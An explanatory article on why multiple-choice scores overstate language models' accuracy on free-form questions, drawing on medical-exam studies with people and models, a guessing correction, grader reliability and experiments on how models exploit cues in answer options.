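# Why multiple-choice scores overstate what language models can do on free-form questions

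## Multiple-choice and free-form questions, and how each is scored

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. Developers and outside researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions like those in a school or licensing exam, and a model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the right option. But people mostly ask language models questions without options. When researchers remove the options from a benchmark and give the same model only the questions, its score usually falls, sometimes by a lot. A multiple-choice score can therefore overestimate how often a model will be right in ordinary use.

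A multiple-choice question comes with a fixed list of answers, exactly one of which counts as correct. The text above the list is the stem, and the wrong answers on the list are distractors. A free-form question has no list, so the answerer has to produce something: a phrase, an essay, a program. Here is one short question in both formats:

- Multiple-choice: Give a prime number between 20 and 30. (A) 21 (B) 23 (C) 25 (D) 27
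- Free-form: Give a prime number between 20 and 30.

In the multiple-choice version, only B is correct, and a grader only has to check the letter. In the free-form version, 23 and 29 are both correct, and so is "twenty-three" or a paragraph of working that ends in 29. The multiple-choice version is also easier for someone who is unsure about primes, because they may notice that 25 is five times five and that 21 and 27 are multiples of three, then choose 23 without checking that it is prime.

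### Choosing an answer and producing one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines this difference formally. For a question Q, let A_Q be the set of all correct answers. On the free-form version, the model receives only Q and returns a response R, which is right if it belongs to A_Q. On the multiple-choice version, the model receives Q, one answer a from A_Q, and distractors w₁, w₂ and so on that are not in A_Q. The response is right only if it equals a. In the example above, A_Q contains 23 and 29 in every possible wording, a is 23, and the distractors are 21, 25 and 27.

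Adding the options makes grading easy because it leaves only one acceptable response, but it also changes the task. A model given the free-form question must produce some member of A_Q, whereas a model given the options only has to separate a from the distractors. It can use any difference between them, even one unrelated to the question. For example, one option may look unlike the others. Chandak and colleagues show a question from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, on which DeepSeek v3 picked the correct option but answered incorrectly when given the question alone.

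To score a free-form answer, somebody has to decide whether R belongs to A_Q, and for most questions nobody can write A_Q out in full. A program can still score some answers. It can compare strings when the only right answer is a single name or date, check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, or run the model's code against tests. These methods don't work for answers in ordinary English, which can be paraphrased in too many ways. For a long time human experts had to grade those answers, which was slow and expensive, but recent language models can now do much of the comparing.

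*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) traces the use of multiple-choice questions in machine reading research to MCTest, a 2013 collection of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. MCTest's makers wanted to avoid the ambiguity of free text. Larger collections followed, including MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects and became a standard benchmark for language models.

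Raman and colleagues also collected figures on how common the format is. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in 2024, three of the four datasets in its blog post were multiple-choice. Multiple-choice tasks made up 66% of those in Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1 the same year, and 32% of those in HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks for comparing models. Only 7.2% of user requests in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, were in a multiple-choice style. The ShareGPT figure is a rough guide, because it comes from a 2023 analysis and people who share their conversations may not be typical users, but the sample would have to be very unusual to explain the gap between 7% and 66%.

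### What guessing can explain

Part of the difference between the two formats needs no psychology at all. Suppose a model can produce the right answer to a fraction p of the questions, picks the right option on every one of those, and guesses blindly among the k options on the rest. A blind guess succeeds 1/k of the time (the chance level), so

expected score = p + (1 − p)/k.

A model that knows half the answers, in this sense, should score 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% with four options and 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% with ten. These scores assume blind guessing, which is the worst case. If the same model can rule out two of the four options on every question it does not know, it guesses between the remaining two and scores 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 75%. Its score on the unknown questions depends on how many options it cannot rule out, so a ten-option question with eight obviously wrong options is no harder than a two-option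 question.

The simplest measure of the difference is the format gap: multiple-choice accuracy minus free-form accuracy for the same model on the same questions, in percentage points. In the examples so far it is 12.5, 5 and 25 points. The trouble with the raw gap is that it mixes the luck any guesser would have with whatever else the options provide. Raman and colleagues take the luck out. Let A_MC be a model's accuracy with options and A_FT its accuracy on the free-form versions. If A_FT stands in for p, the guessing model predicts

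A_MC = A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT(k − 1)/k.

Subtract that prediction from the accuracy actually observed, and the remainder is the excess E:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

A model that guesses blindly on every question it cannot answer has an E of zero, whatever its level. An E of 0.12 means that, per 100 questions, 12 correct answers depend on the options and cannot be explained by blind guessing. The table shows the calculation for the cases above and two more.

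| Accuracy without options | Options on the list | Options left after elimination | Expected accuracy with options | Format gap (points) | E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 75% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 75% | 25 | 20 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 70% | 30 | 15 |

E can be positive even if the model hasn't cheated. Ruling out two distractors often takes real knowledge of the subject, though not enough to produce the answer. E also depends on A_FT being a fair measure of what the model knows. If the question becomes vague without the options, or if the grader rejects good paraphrases, A_FT falls and E rises. Because A_MC cannot exceed 100%, E can be at most (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, which is 7.5 points when free-form accuracy is 90% and there are four options. A small E from a very strong model is therefore weak evidence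 that the model makes little use of the options.

### What happened when people took both kinds of test

Histories of education usually trace the multiple-choice test to Frederick Kelly, who finished a doctoral thesis in Kansas in 1914. According to an extract from Anya Kamenetz's book *The Test*, reprinted by Hack Education (2015), Kelly had noticed that teachers differed in how they judged student work, and he proposed standard tests with predetermined answers as the cure. *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915) describes the result, a timed reading test that whole groups of pupils could take without writing a sentence. The Japan Times' *Model T testing in the Internet age* (2011) puts more weight on secondary school enrolment in the United States, which had grown from 200,000 in 1890 to more than 1.5 million, so that schools needed to process pupils quickly. The article also blames a wartime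 shortage of teachers, but that seems unlikely to explain a thesis finished three years before the country entered the war. Benchmark makers today give the same reasons for using multiple choice, consistency and speed, but neither has much bearing on whether choosing an answer takes the same ability as producing one.

Medical educators have pressed that question hardest, because doctors have to diagnose patients without a list of options to choose from. When the National Board of Medical Examiners, which produces licensing exams for American doctors, adopted the multiple-choice format in the 1950s, some state boards stopped recognising its exams. The usual worry is cueing. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, a study of medical undergraduates, defines cueing as answering from cues in the question or its options rather than from knowledge of the content.

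In an early study of the two formats, Newble, Baxter and Elmslie (1979) gave students and doctors both kinds of questions on what a hospital intern should know. In every comparison, scores were significantly higher when options were given, and the difference was larger for junior and less competent students than for competent doctors. Newble and colleagues attributed this mainly to cueing and concluded that final medical exams should consist mostly of free-form questions. But the pattern across ability levels is weaker evidence for cueing than it seems, because blind guessing also helps people more the less they know. It adds (1 − p)/k to the score of someone who knows a fraction p of the answers, where k is the number of options. With five options, a student who knows 40% of the answers gains 12 points and a doctor who knows 80% gains 4, even if the options provide no cues.

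Later trials could compare people's results directly with the guessing rate. They used what medical educators call very-short-answer questions, which are free-form questions that need only a few words. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) gave 266 medical students 15 clinical cases, first without options and then with them, and did not let anyone go back to change an answer. On all 15 cases, more students answered correctly with options. On a question about the blood film of a patient with haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a disease that destroys red blood cells and damages the kidneys, 141 students answered correctly without options. Of the other 125, 113 (90%) answered correctly once they saw the list, where guessing among five options would give 20%. On a question about suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication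 of diabetes, 42 students thought of testing for ketones without options, and another 165 picked that test from the list.

Sam's group then ran a much larger trial, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019), in which 1,417 volunteers from 20 British medical schools answered 50 questions without options and then immediately answered the same 50 with five options each. Mean scores were 21 points higher with options. On the main measure, students who had missed a question in free form got it right from the list 42.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 48.6%). Someone guessing blindly among m options succeeds 1/m of the time, so 42.7% is the rate expected if students had narrowed the five options to between two and three. Marking all the free-form answers took 24.5 hours of clinicians' time, which cost about £2,655.

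In both trials, every student saw each question twice, first without the options and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question a second time. In another of the group's experiments, half the students saw the options first. The difference between formats was considerably smaller for them, presumably because they remembered the options when they took the free-form test.

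Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, removed this problem by random assignment. They took 100 questions from the pool for the American licensing exam, deleted the options, and changed "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" to "what is the most likely diagnosis". Over a year, they added four of these questions per student, two in each format, to a real internal medicine exam that counted towards students' grades. Nobody saw the same question in both formats, and on average 176 students answered each free-form version. Three physicians then read a sample of the answers and excluded 29 of the 100 questions as too ambiguous to mark without options. A typical excluded question asked for the "best next step in diagnosis", where students could have seen from the options that the examiners wanted a lab test.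 On the remaining 71 questions, students were right 80% of the time with options and 65% without.

That 15-point difference is probably the cleanest number in this literature, and it is smaller than the 21 points in the British trial. If each question had five options, the guessing model would raise a score of 65% to 72%, leaving 8 of the 15 points unexplained. Mee and colleagues think even this overstates the effect of guessing. People who guess blindly should choose each option about equally often, so the share who pick the least popular wrong option shows roughly how many correct answers blind guessing adds. On these questions, that share was 1% of students. By this estimate, guessing explains about one of the 15 points, and the rest comes from students who knew enough to recognise the answer or rule out the other options, but not enough to write it down.

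Thirteen of the 71 questions were easier without answer options, an effect that testing researchers call negative cueing. Mee and colleagues found no clear sign that these questions had a single very tempting distractor, which would be the natural explanation.

A recent attempt to pool the research gave a less clear result. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) combined six cohorts with 1,191 participants and found free-form scores 0.52 standard deviations lower than multiple-choice scores. The confidence interval ran from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher, so the result was compatible with no difference. Most of the uncertainty came from one study, whose students did much better in free form. Without it, the difference grew to 0.86 standard deviations and the remaining cohorts agreed closely. Dropping the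 only study that disagrees calls for caution. There is some independent reason to doubt that study, because its investigators marked the free-form answers by hand themselves, but the five remaining cohorts come from only two studies.

### A shift in level or a change in ranking

Many testing researchers still defend multiple choice because an exam can be used either to estimate how much each person knows or to rank people. Answer options that raise everyone's score make the estimates too high but may not change the ranking.

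Under the guessing model, two language models that answer 40% and 60% of free-form questions correctly should score 55% and 70% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Their order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Someone could still use the multiple-choice scores to pick the better model, but would put its error rate at 30% when it is 40% on free-form questions.

Multiple-choice scoring can change the ranking of models only if some benefit more from the options than others. In the first and last rows of the table, a model that knows 50% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest scores 62.5%, while a model that knows only 40% but can always rule out two distractors scores 70% and so ranks higher despite knowing less.

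This seems to happen rarely among people, at least over a whole exam. In a meta-analysis of studies that tested the same examinees in both formats, Rodriguez found an average correlation of 0.92 between the two scores when the question stems were the same (21 studies) and 0.85 when they were not (35 studies). A correlation of 1 would mean that each score predicts the other perfectly. The agreement may depend on the subject. In American high school tests, Lissitz and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 for algebra and biology but 0.74 for English. Lambert Schuwirth, who has studied cueing in medical exams, reached a similar view from matched tests. Questions with options were somewhat easier, but the two tests were about equally reliable, at 0.87 with options and 0.88 without. Reliability measures how consistently a test separates strong candidates from weak ones. Schuwirth and Van Der Vleuten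 (2004) argued that what a question asks matters more than how the candidate records the answer, and that examiners should keep open-ended questions for what multiple choice cannot test.

Mee and colleagues correlated success on each question with the student's score on the rest of the exam, which was entirely multiple-choice. The average correlation was 0.18 for questions with options and 0.19 for those without, so the free-form questions predicted a multiple-choice score at least as well as the multiple-choice questions did. They conclude that the two formats measure much the same ability on somewhat different scales. Free-form questions took longer to answer, 105 seconds against 83, so an exam of fixed length can hold more multiple-choice questions, which makes its ranking more reliable.

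This conflicts with Newble less than it appears to. Newble was asking whether an intern would know what to do, which is a question about level of performance, and a correlation doesn't measure level. If every student scored exactly 15 points lower without the options, the correlation between formats would be 1, but the multiple-choice exam would still overstate what every student could do unprompted.

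It is less clear that the high correlations between human students' multiple-choice and free-form scores carry over to language models. Most of those students learned to recognise and recall the same material together. Two models with different training may not get equal help from a list of options, and Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed places in the rankings when they had to answer without one.

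## Medical exam questions with the answer options removed

Students in the British and American trials scored 21 and 15 points lower without answer options. Language models lose more points. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models the same 2,576 medical exam questions with and without options, and the models scored 31 points lower without them.

The questions came from three public collections. MedQA-USMLE supplied 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing exam, most of which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in care. MedMCQA supplied 1,000 shorter questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which usually test a single fact. The other 303 came from MedBullets, a bank of practice cases for the later stages of the American exam. Each question had four options. The models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers,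 ranged from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026.

In the first setting, a model saw the question with its options and picked one. In the second, it saw only the question and answered in its own words. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compared that answer with the text of the option recorded as correct. Nananukul and Kejriwal left out a fourth collection, PubMedQA. Its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so hiding the options changes very little.

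### How far scores fell

Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model did significantly worse without options. From 50.9%, the guessing model predicts a score of 50.9 + 49.1/4 = 63.2% with options, so blind guessing explains about 12 of the 31 points and leaves 19. The same calculation works for each collection:

| Collection | With options | Without options | Format gap (points) | Explained by blind guessing | Left over (E) |
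|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 | 14.8 | 20.8 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| All 2,576 questions | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 12.3 | 19.0 |

If the models still got every question right that they had answered correctly in free form, they must have picked the correct option on about 64% of the questions they had missed to reach their multiple-choice score of 82.3%. Someone who always narrowed the options to two and then guessed would get 50% of those questions right. The British students got 42.7%, though they had five options.

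GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 23.9 points, and was also the most accurate model without options (65.9%). Google's MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, the only models with specialised medical training, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Some models changed rank as a result. MedGemma 27B fell from fifth of the twelve with options to eighth without them, while OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh.

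Larger models led smaller ones from the same developer by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 points without. Nananukul and Kejriwal correctly conclude that multiple-choice scores make small models look closer to the best ones than they are, which matters to hospitals that want a small model they can run on their own computers. With four options, blind guessing alone would shrink a 13.4-point lead to 10.05 points, almost exactly the 10.1 observed. After correcting for guessing, the smaller and larger models both gained about 19 points from the options on average, so the narrower lead doesn't mean that small models make more use of the options.

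### Whether the models remembered the questions

These collections are public and widely copied online, so the models may have been trained on the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this with a reconstruction test, in which they showed a model only the answer options and asked it to write the original question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus recreated 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%.

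A quarter is less surprising than it sounds, because a knowledgeable person could recreate some of these questions without ever having seen them. If the options are five kinds of hernia, the question probably describes a hernia and asks for its name. Two independent runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 of the accepted reconstructions. Both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This is weak evidence, because the reconstruction prompt had told the models not to invent patient details. In a second, stricter check, the models saw the first half of each of 180 questions and had to finish it word for word. They came close in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the collection and in 4 of 2,160 when it did not.

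Even if the models had remembered every question they recreated, memory would account for little of their scores. Each model failed to recreate between 73% and 91% of the questions. On those, average accuracy with options was 81.0%, compared with 82.3% on all questions. Memory also doesn't explain why accuracy fell when the options were removed. It fell by 32.6 points on the questions that models could not recreate and by 25.5 points on those they could. The smaller drop makes sense, since a model that remembers an answer can give it without seeing the options.

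Models scored higher on the questions they could recreate, by 7.4 points with options and 14.5 without, and Nananukul and Kejriwal think familiarity may help slightly. The simpler explanation is that some questions are easy both to answer and to recreate. Their supplement supports this. When they compared different models on the same question, those that recreated it were no more likely to answer it correctly. The test can still miss some memorized answers, because a model might recall the answer when it sees the question but be unable to recreate the question from the options.

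### Questions that need their options

Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in their sets, including some that nobody could fairly answer without the answer options. One MedMCQA question asks only for the true statement about a particular baby tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, but a model gets credit only for the one the examiners had in mind.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) offer a way to estimate how common this is. In *ReMedQA*, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen out questions that depend on their options from the same MedQA test set and from the MedMCQA set that Nananukul and Kejriwal sampled. GPT-4.1 kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions but only about 3,000 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions, removing about 28%. If the same share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions were unanswerable without options, and the models got all of those wrong, the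 models' accuracy on the rest would be 57% and the format gap would fall from 36 points to about 20. This is the extreme case, because models will sometimes give the intended answer to a vague question.

This screen rejected very few MedQA questions, probably too few. The physicians in Mee and colleagues' trial threw out 29 of 100 questions from the same exam's pool. Suppose 29% of MedQA is equally unclear and the models got 30% of those questions right in free form, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. Accuracy on the clear questions would then be 71%, and the part of the gap that blind guessing can't explain would shrink from 18.5 points to about 9.5. Unclear questions could therefore account for a large share of the 19 points.

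### Whether the models worked as hard without the options

A fair comparison would also let the models reason for equally long with and without answer options. The only evidence on this is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) they used. The twelve models used a total of 80.5 million tokens with options and 21.4 million without, but only the first total includes the 500 PubMedQA questions. The averages per question are about 2,180 tokens with options and 690 without.

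The totals count both the text a model reads and the text it writes, so that threefold difference doesn't mean the models did a third of the reasoning. The average price per token gives some indication of which part shrank, because providers usually charge more for the text a model writes. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.79 per million tokens with options and $3.02 without, which suggests that most of its reduction in tokens came from shorter prompts and that it wrote nearly as much without the options. The average price also rose for six other models.

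The results look different for MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B, which used roughly nine to eleven times fewer tokens per question without options, at a lower average price per token. MedGemma 27B went from about 1,620 tokens to 180. A MedQA question alone averages 118 words, so the model can have written little beyond the answer. Qwen 3.5 9B went from 5,730 to 530. According to Nananukul and Kejriwal's supplement, when it had the options it used its reasoning mode, in which a model writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. It seems not to have used that mode without them.

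These three models also lost the most: 40.0, 37.6 and 36.8 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the options, but it seems at least as likely that the MedGemma models did badly in free form because they answered without working anything out. The other nine models lost 29.1 points on average, about 17 more than blind guessing can explain. Unequal effort is therefore a better explanation for why these three models lost the most than for why all the models lost so much.

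### How much depends on the grader

A grader that rejects correct answers would make the gap look larger than it is. Claude Sonnet 5, the grader, made no mistakes on the easiest cases, accepting all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejecting all 482 that repeated a wrong one. For the harder cases, Nananukul and Kejriwal hired an expert to review 25 of its acceptances and 25 of its rejections. The expert agreed with 49 of the 50 and called the other borderline, because the answer named DNA damage in general where the reference answer specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

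The expert was a licensed veterinarian. A physician would have been better at judging whether diagnoses are equivalent in a human patient, although the two professions share much of the same physiology and pharmacology. The expert also saw the grader's verdict and reasons before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The expert found no mistakes in 25 rejections, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. If Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly rejected 11% of the answers it marked as incorrect, the models' real free-form accuracy would be about 56%, five points higher than reported.

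Cocchieri and colleagues' results show how much these choices can matter. They tested eleven models on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. Without options, the large models scored only about four or five points lower, and small models often scored higher. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested two of these models. GPT-OSS 120B, one of two models they ran outside their main twelve, scored 27 points lower without options in their test and about four points lower in Cocchieri's. MedGemma 4B scored 40 points lower in their test and a few points higher in Cocchieri's.

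Cocchieri's team kept nearly all of MedQA, where GPT-OSS 120B lost 22 points in the other study, so dropping unsuitable questions can't explain a disagreement this large. Two other differences probably matter more. Cocchieri's team had GPT-4.1 rewrite the final sentence of each question to make sense without the options, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal just deleted the options. Cocchieri's team also used a first grader that was given the four original options and matched the model's answer to the closest one. This could easily earn "DNA damage" full credit if no other option mentioned DNA. Answers that matched nothing went to a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could still accept them as correct. A medical specialist reviewed 200 of the second grader's decisions and found 81% fully correct and another 7% partly acceptable.

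Showing the options to the grader brings back some of the help that the free-form test was meant to remove, so the gap of four or five points probably understates the true difference. The 31-point gap probably overstates it, for the opposite reasons. Grading the same answers both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the grading, but nobody has done this yet.

### Models and people compared

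In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) compared how much models and people rely on answer options in medical questions. If the free-form questions are unclear, people should struggle with them too. The researchers built FreeMedQA, a benchmark that pairs free-form medical questions with multiple-choice versions, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on it. Without options, the models' average accuracy fell by 39.43% and people's by 22.29%.

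Singh and colleagues describe the models' fall as absolute, which means it is in percentage points. A model that starts at 80% would end at about 41% after losing 39 points, but at about 49% after losing 39% of its score. They don't label the human drop as absolute, but they compare it directly with the models' fall, so it is presumably in points too. The human drop is close to what the British students lost.

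Blind guessing among four options can add at most 25 points, and that much only for someone who knows nothing, so it can't explain a 39-point loss. The models lost 17 points more than people did. Unclear questions are unlikely to explain that gap, since they should hurt both, but a difference in knowledge could, because guessing and elimination help more when the test-taker knows little. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

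In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues masked more and more of each question until the models saw none of it. Free-form accuracy fell to near zero. With options, the models still scored 6.70 points above chance on average, and GPT-4o picked the right option 37.34% of the time. So models can get some answers right from the options alone. Newer models are better at this. The three that Cocchieri and colleagues tested with the question hidden typically got between 40% and 50% right, where blind guessing would give 25%. In Singh's experiments, though, the 7 points above chance were far fewer than the 39 points the models lost without options, so most of the help must come from reading the options together with the question.

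The gap can narrow as a model improves. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports two rounds of tests on 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam. In the first round, GPT-4 answered 88% correctly with options and 68% without. In the second, it scored 94% and 82%, so the gap fell from 20 points to 12. The gap narrowed partly because a model that already scores 88% with options has little room to improve there. It narrowed most on the 61 questions that needed several steps of reasoning, from 26 points to 15.

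### Changing the options instead of removing them

Exam questions can also be made harder to answer by elimination without turning them into free-form questions. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, did both. They collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, some of them in official English versions, and tested 21 models. All the questions had five options. About two thirds suited one of four changes:

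- **Numbered statements.** Some questions list several statements and offer combinations of them as options, such as "1, 2" or "3 only". Lasik and colleagues removed the combinations, so the model had to list exactly the true statements.
- **Combined options.** Others include options like "answers A and B are correct". With these removed, the model had to select every correct answer.
- **None-of-the-above replacement.** In a question about a hernia, the correct option, "direct inguinal hernia", became "none of the answers is correct". The model then had to reject the other four kinds of hernia.
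- **No options.** Where the stem was enough by itself, they deleted the whole list. One such question describes a woman with heavy periods, fatigue and an enlarged womb, and asks for the likely blood result and diagnosis. The reference answer is anaemia and uterine myomas, which are benign growths in the womb.

The first two changes remove a useful shortcut. One of the numbered-statement questions lists three claims about the side effects of chemotherapy. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A model that knows only that the third claim is false can rule out three of the five options and has a 50% chance of guessing right between the other two. Without the options, it has to judge all three claims correctly.

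The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost about 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. These figures look very like Nananukul and Kejriwal's 31 points, but they measure something else. They average only the first three changes, in which the model still has statements or options to choose from, and leave out the questions with no options at all. On the Polish final exam for medical graduates, Qwen3.5-122B scored as follows:

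| Change | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered statements | 84.0% | 62.8% |
| Combined options | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| None-of-the-above replacement | 88.3% | 52.8% |
| No options | not reported | 68.0% |

Replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct" lowered scores the most, but the resulting scores reflect a model's habits as well as its knowledge. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, rose from 33% to 61% on the Polish questions changed this way and fell from 63% to 20% on the English ones. Lasik and colleagues concluded that it had a habit of choosing that option in Polish. A model with a habit of avoiding the option would score poorly even if it knew every answer.

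Lasik and colleagues don't report how the models did on the original multiple-choice versions of the free-form questions, so readers can't calculate a format gap from their results. The nearest comparison is a rough one between the free-form questions and the full exams with options. Averaged over seven sets of exams, Qwen3.5-122B scored 63% on the former and 75% on the latter. Blind guessing among five options on the questions it missed would raise 63% to about 70%, which leaves less than 5 points unexplained. But the free-form questions may have been easier than the rest, since Lasik and colleagues chose questions that could be answered from the stem alone.

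The 63% may also be too high. Lasik and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade the free-form answers and had medical experts grade a sample of other models' answers. Of 743 answers, the experts accepted 220 and DeepSeek accepted 270. Language models that graded the same kind of answers tended to overlook errors in extra material added to a correct answer, while the doctors marked those answers down.

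## How language models use the answer options

In most of the medical tests, answer options raised models' scores by more than blind guessing can explain, but the scores alone don't show how. A model might single out an option that looks different from the rest, rule out options it can identify as wrong, or check each one against the question. Researchers have tried to distinguish these strategies by changing one part of the test at a time. They hide the question, withhold the options until the model has finished reasoning, delete the correct option, or mix in options from other questions.

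### Choosing an option without seeing the question

Choice-only accuracy is the score a model gets when it sees a question's options but not the question. If the options contained no clues to the answer, this score would be at chance level. To find out how high it can get, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without the question. They used one part of each benchmark for training and another for testing.

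| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Choice-only accuracy after training | Distance covered from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (how a described scene continues) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

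The last column puts benchmarks with different numbers of options on one scale. It equals (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where A is choice-only accuracy and k is the number of options. The value is 0% when accuracy matches random guessing and 100% when every answer can be identified from the options alone.

These figures show how much information the options contain, which may be far more than an ordinary model uses. During training, Qwen3-4B could learn the habits of whoever wrote each benchmark. Without that training, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that can read the question may not use these cues at all.

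TruthfulQA illustrates how such cues arise. One of its questions is what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. It originally had six options: you will fall in the lake (two options), you will drown, you will die, you will fall in love with yourself, and nothing will happen. The last is correct, and it stands out because it is the only one without a consequence. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis in which simple rules of this kind could in theory reach at most almost 80% on TruthfulQA without the question, and a working version got about two thirds right.

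*New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's makers, explains the cause. They originally wrote TruthfulQA for free-form answers and listed many paraphrases of each wrong answer so that graders would recognise them. When they reused those lists as options, the paraphrases made the correct answer stand out. Their new version has only two options per question, matched where possible in format and length. The trained Qwen3-4B scored its 83% on this version.

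The makers also checked whether models had been using the odd-one-out cue. They reasoned that if the extra options helped, capable models should score higher on the old version than on the new one, but nearly all scored lower. This only rules out heavy use of the cue, because blind guessing succeeds half the time with the new version's two options and a fifth of the time with the old version's five. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 75% on the new version. To score 75% on the old version, it would have to get half of the questions it doesn't know right, which is two and a half times the guessing rate. It could therefore use the cue fairly often and still score lower on the old version.

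Researchers can better test whether a model follows a cue by planting one. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write longer versions of MMLU options without adding any hints, then lengthened one option per question. The models still saw the question. Lengthening the correct option raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 60% to 89%, and lengthening a wrong option lowered it to 36%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed much less, rising from 85% to 90% when the correct option was longer and falling to 83% when a wrong one was. People checked 100 of the rewritten questions and found only one whose meaning had changed. So a small model can rely heavily on a meaningless difference between options even when it sees the question, while a stronger one mostly ignores it. The study did not test reasoning models.

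### Guessing what the question was

Choice-only accuracy can also reflect some knowledge of the subject. If the options are coal, oil, natural gas and wind, the question is probably about renewable energy. A model that works this out and picks wind has used some knowledge of science without seeing the question.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested several explanations for models' accuracy when they see only the answer options, using four open models and three benchmarks. The models beat the strategy of always picking the most common letter in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. To test for memory, the researchers showed the question but put the correct answer in all four positions, or left the options blank. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and none did much better than always picking the most common letter. The models then judged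 each option separately. On two of the benchmarks, MMLU and a set of school science questions called ARC, they were less accurate than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing options.

Finally, they asked the models to write the missing question and answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had picked the correct option and had written a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. Its question never matched the original when it picked a wrong option.

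Newer models are better at answering from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. They also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. When a model tried to guess the ARC question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then picked the correct option and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. For MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

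Some of the reasoning was much cruder. One question was which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. Crude cues like this appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

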